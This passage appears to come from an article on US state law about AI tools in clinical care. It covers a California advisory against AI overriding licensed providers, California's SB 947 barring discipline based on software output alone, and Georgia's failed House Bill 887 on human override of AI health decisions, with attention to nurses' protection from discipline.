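In a January 2025 legal advisory, California's attorney general warned that using AI to override licensed providers' decisions about patients' medical needs may violate the state's ban on corporations practising medicine. The ban could apply to a protocol that leaves clinicians no say. But the advisory doesn't give nurses a way to file a complaint, and it is less clear how far the ban protects nursing decisions.

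Union contracts may also promise no discipline without just cause. SB 947, which Newsom signed alongside AB 1979, will give some protection to employees without a union when it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars California employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. A person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. If a program rates a nurse as a poor performer because she rejects many alerts, her manager will need other evidence before acting. The manager may still discipline her after reading the charts and disagreeing with her overrides.

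Other bills have treated the power to override as a check on software rather than as protection for employees. Georgia's House Bill 887, which was introduced in 2024 but did not pass, would have required that health care decisions resulting from an AI tool be reviewed by someone with authority to override the tool. A hospital could have complied by appointing a physician as the reviewer, which would have given a bedside nurse who objected to an alert no added protection from discipline.
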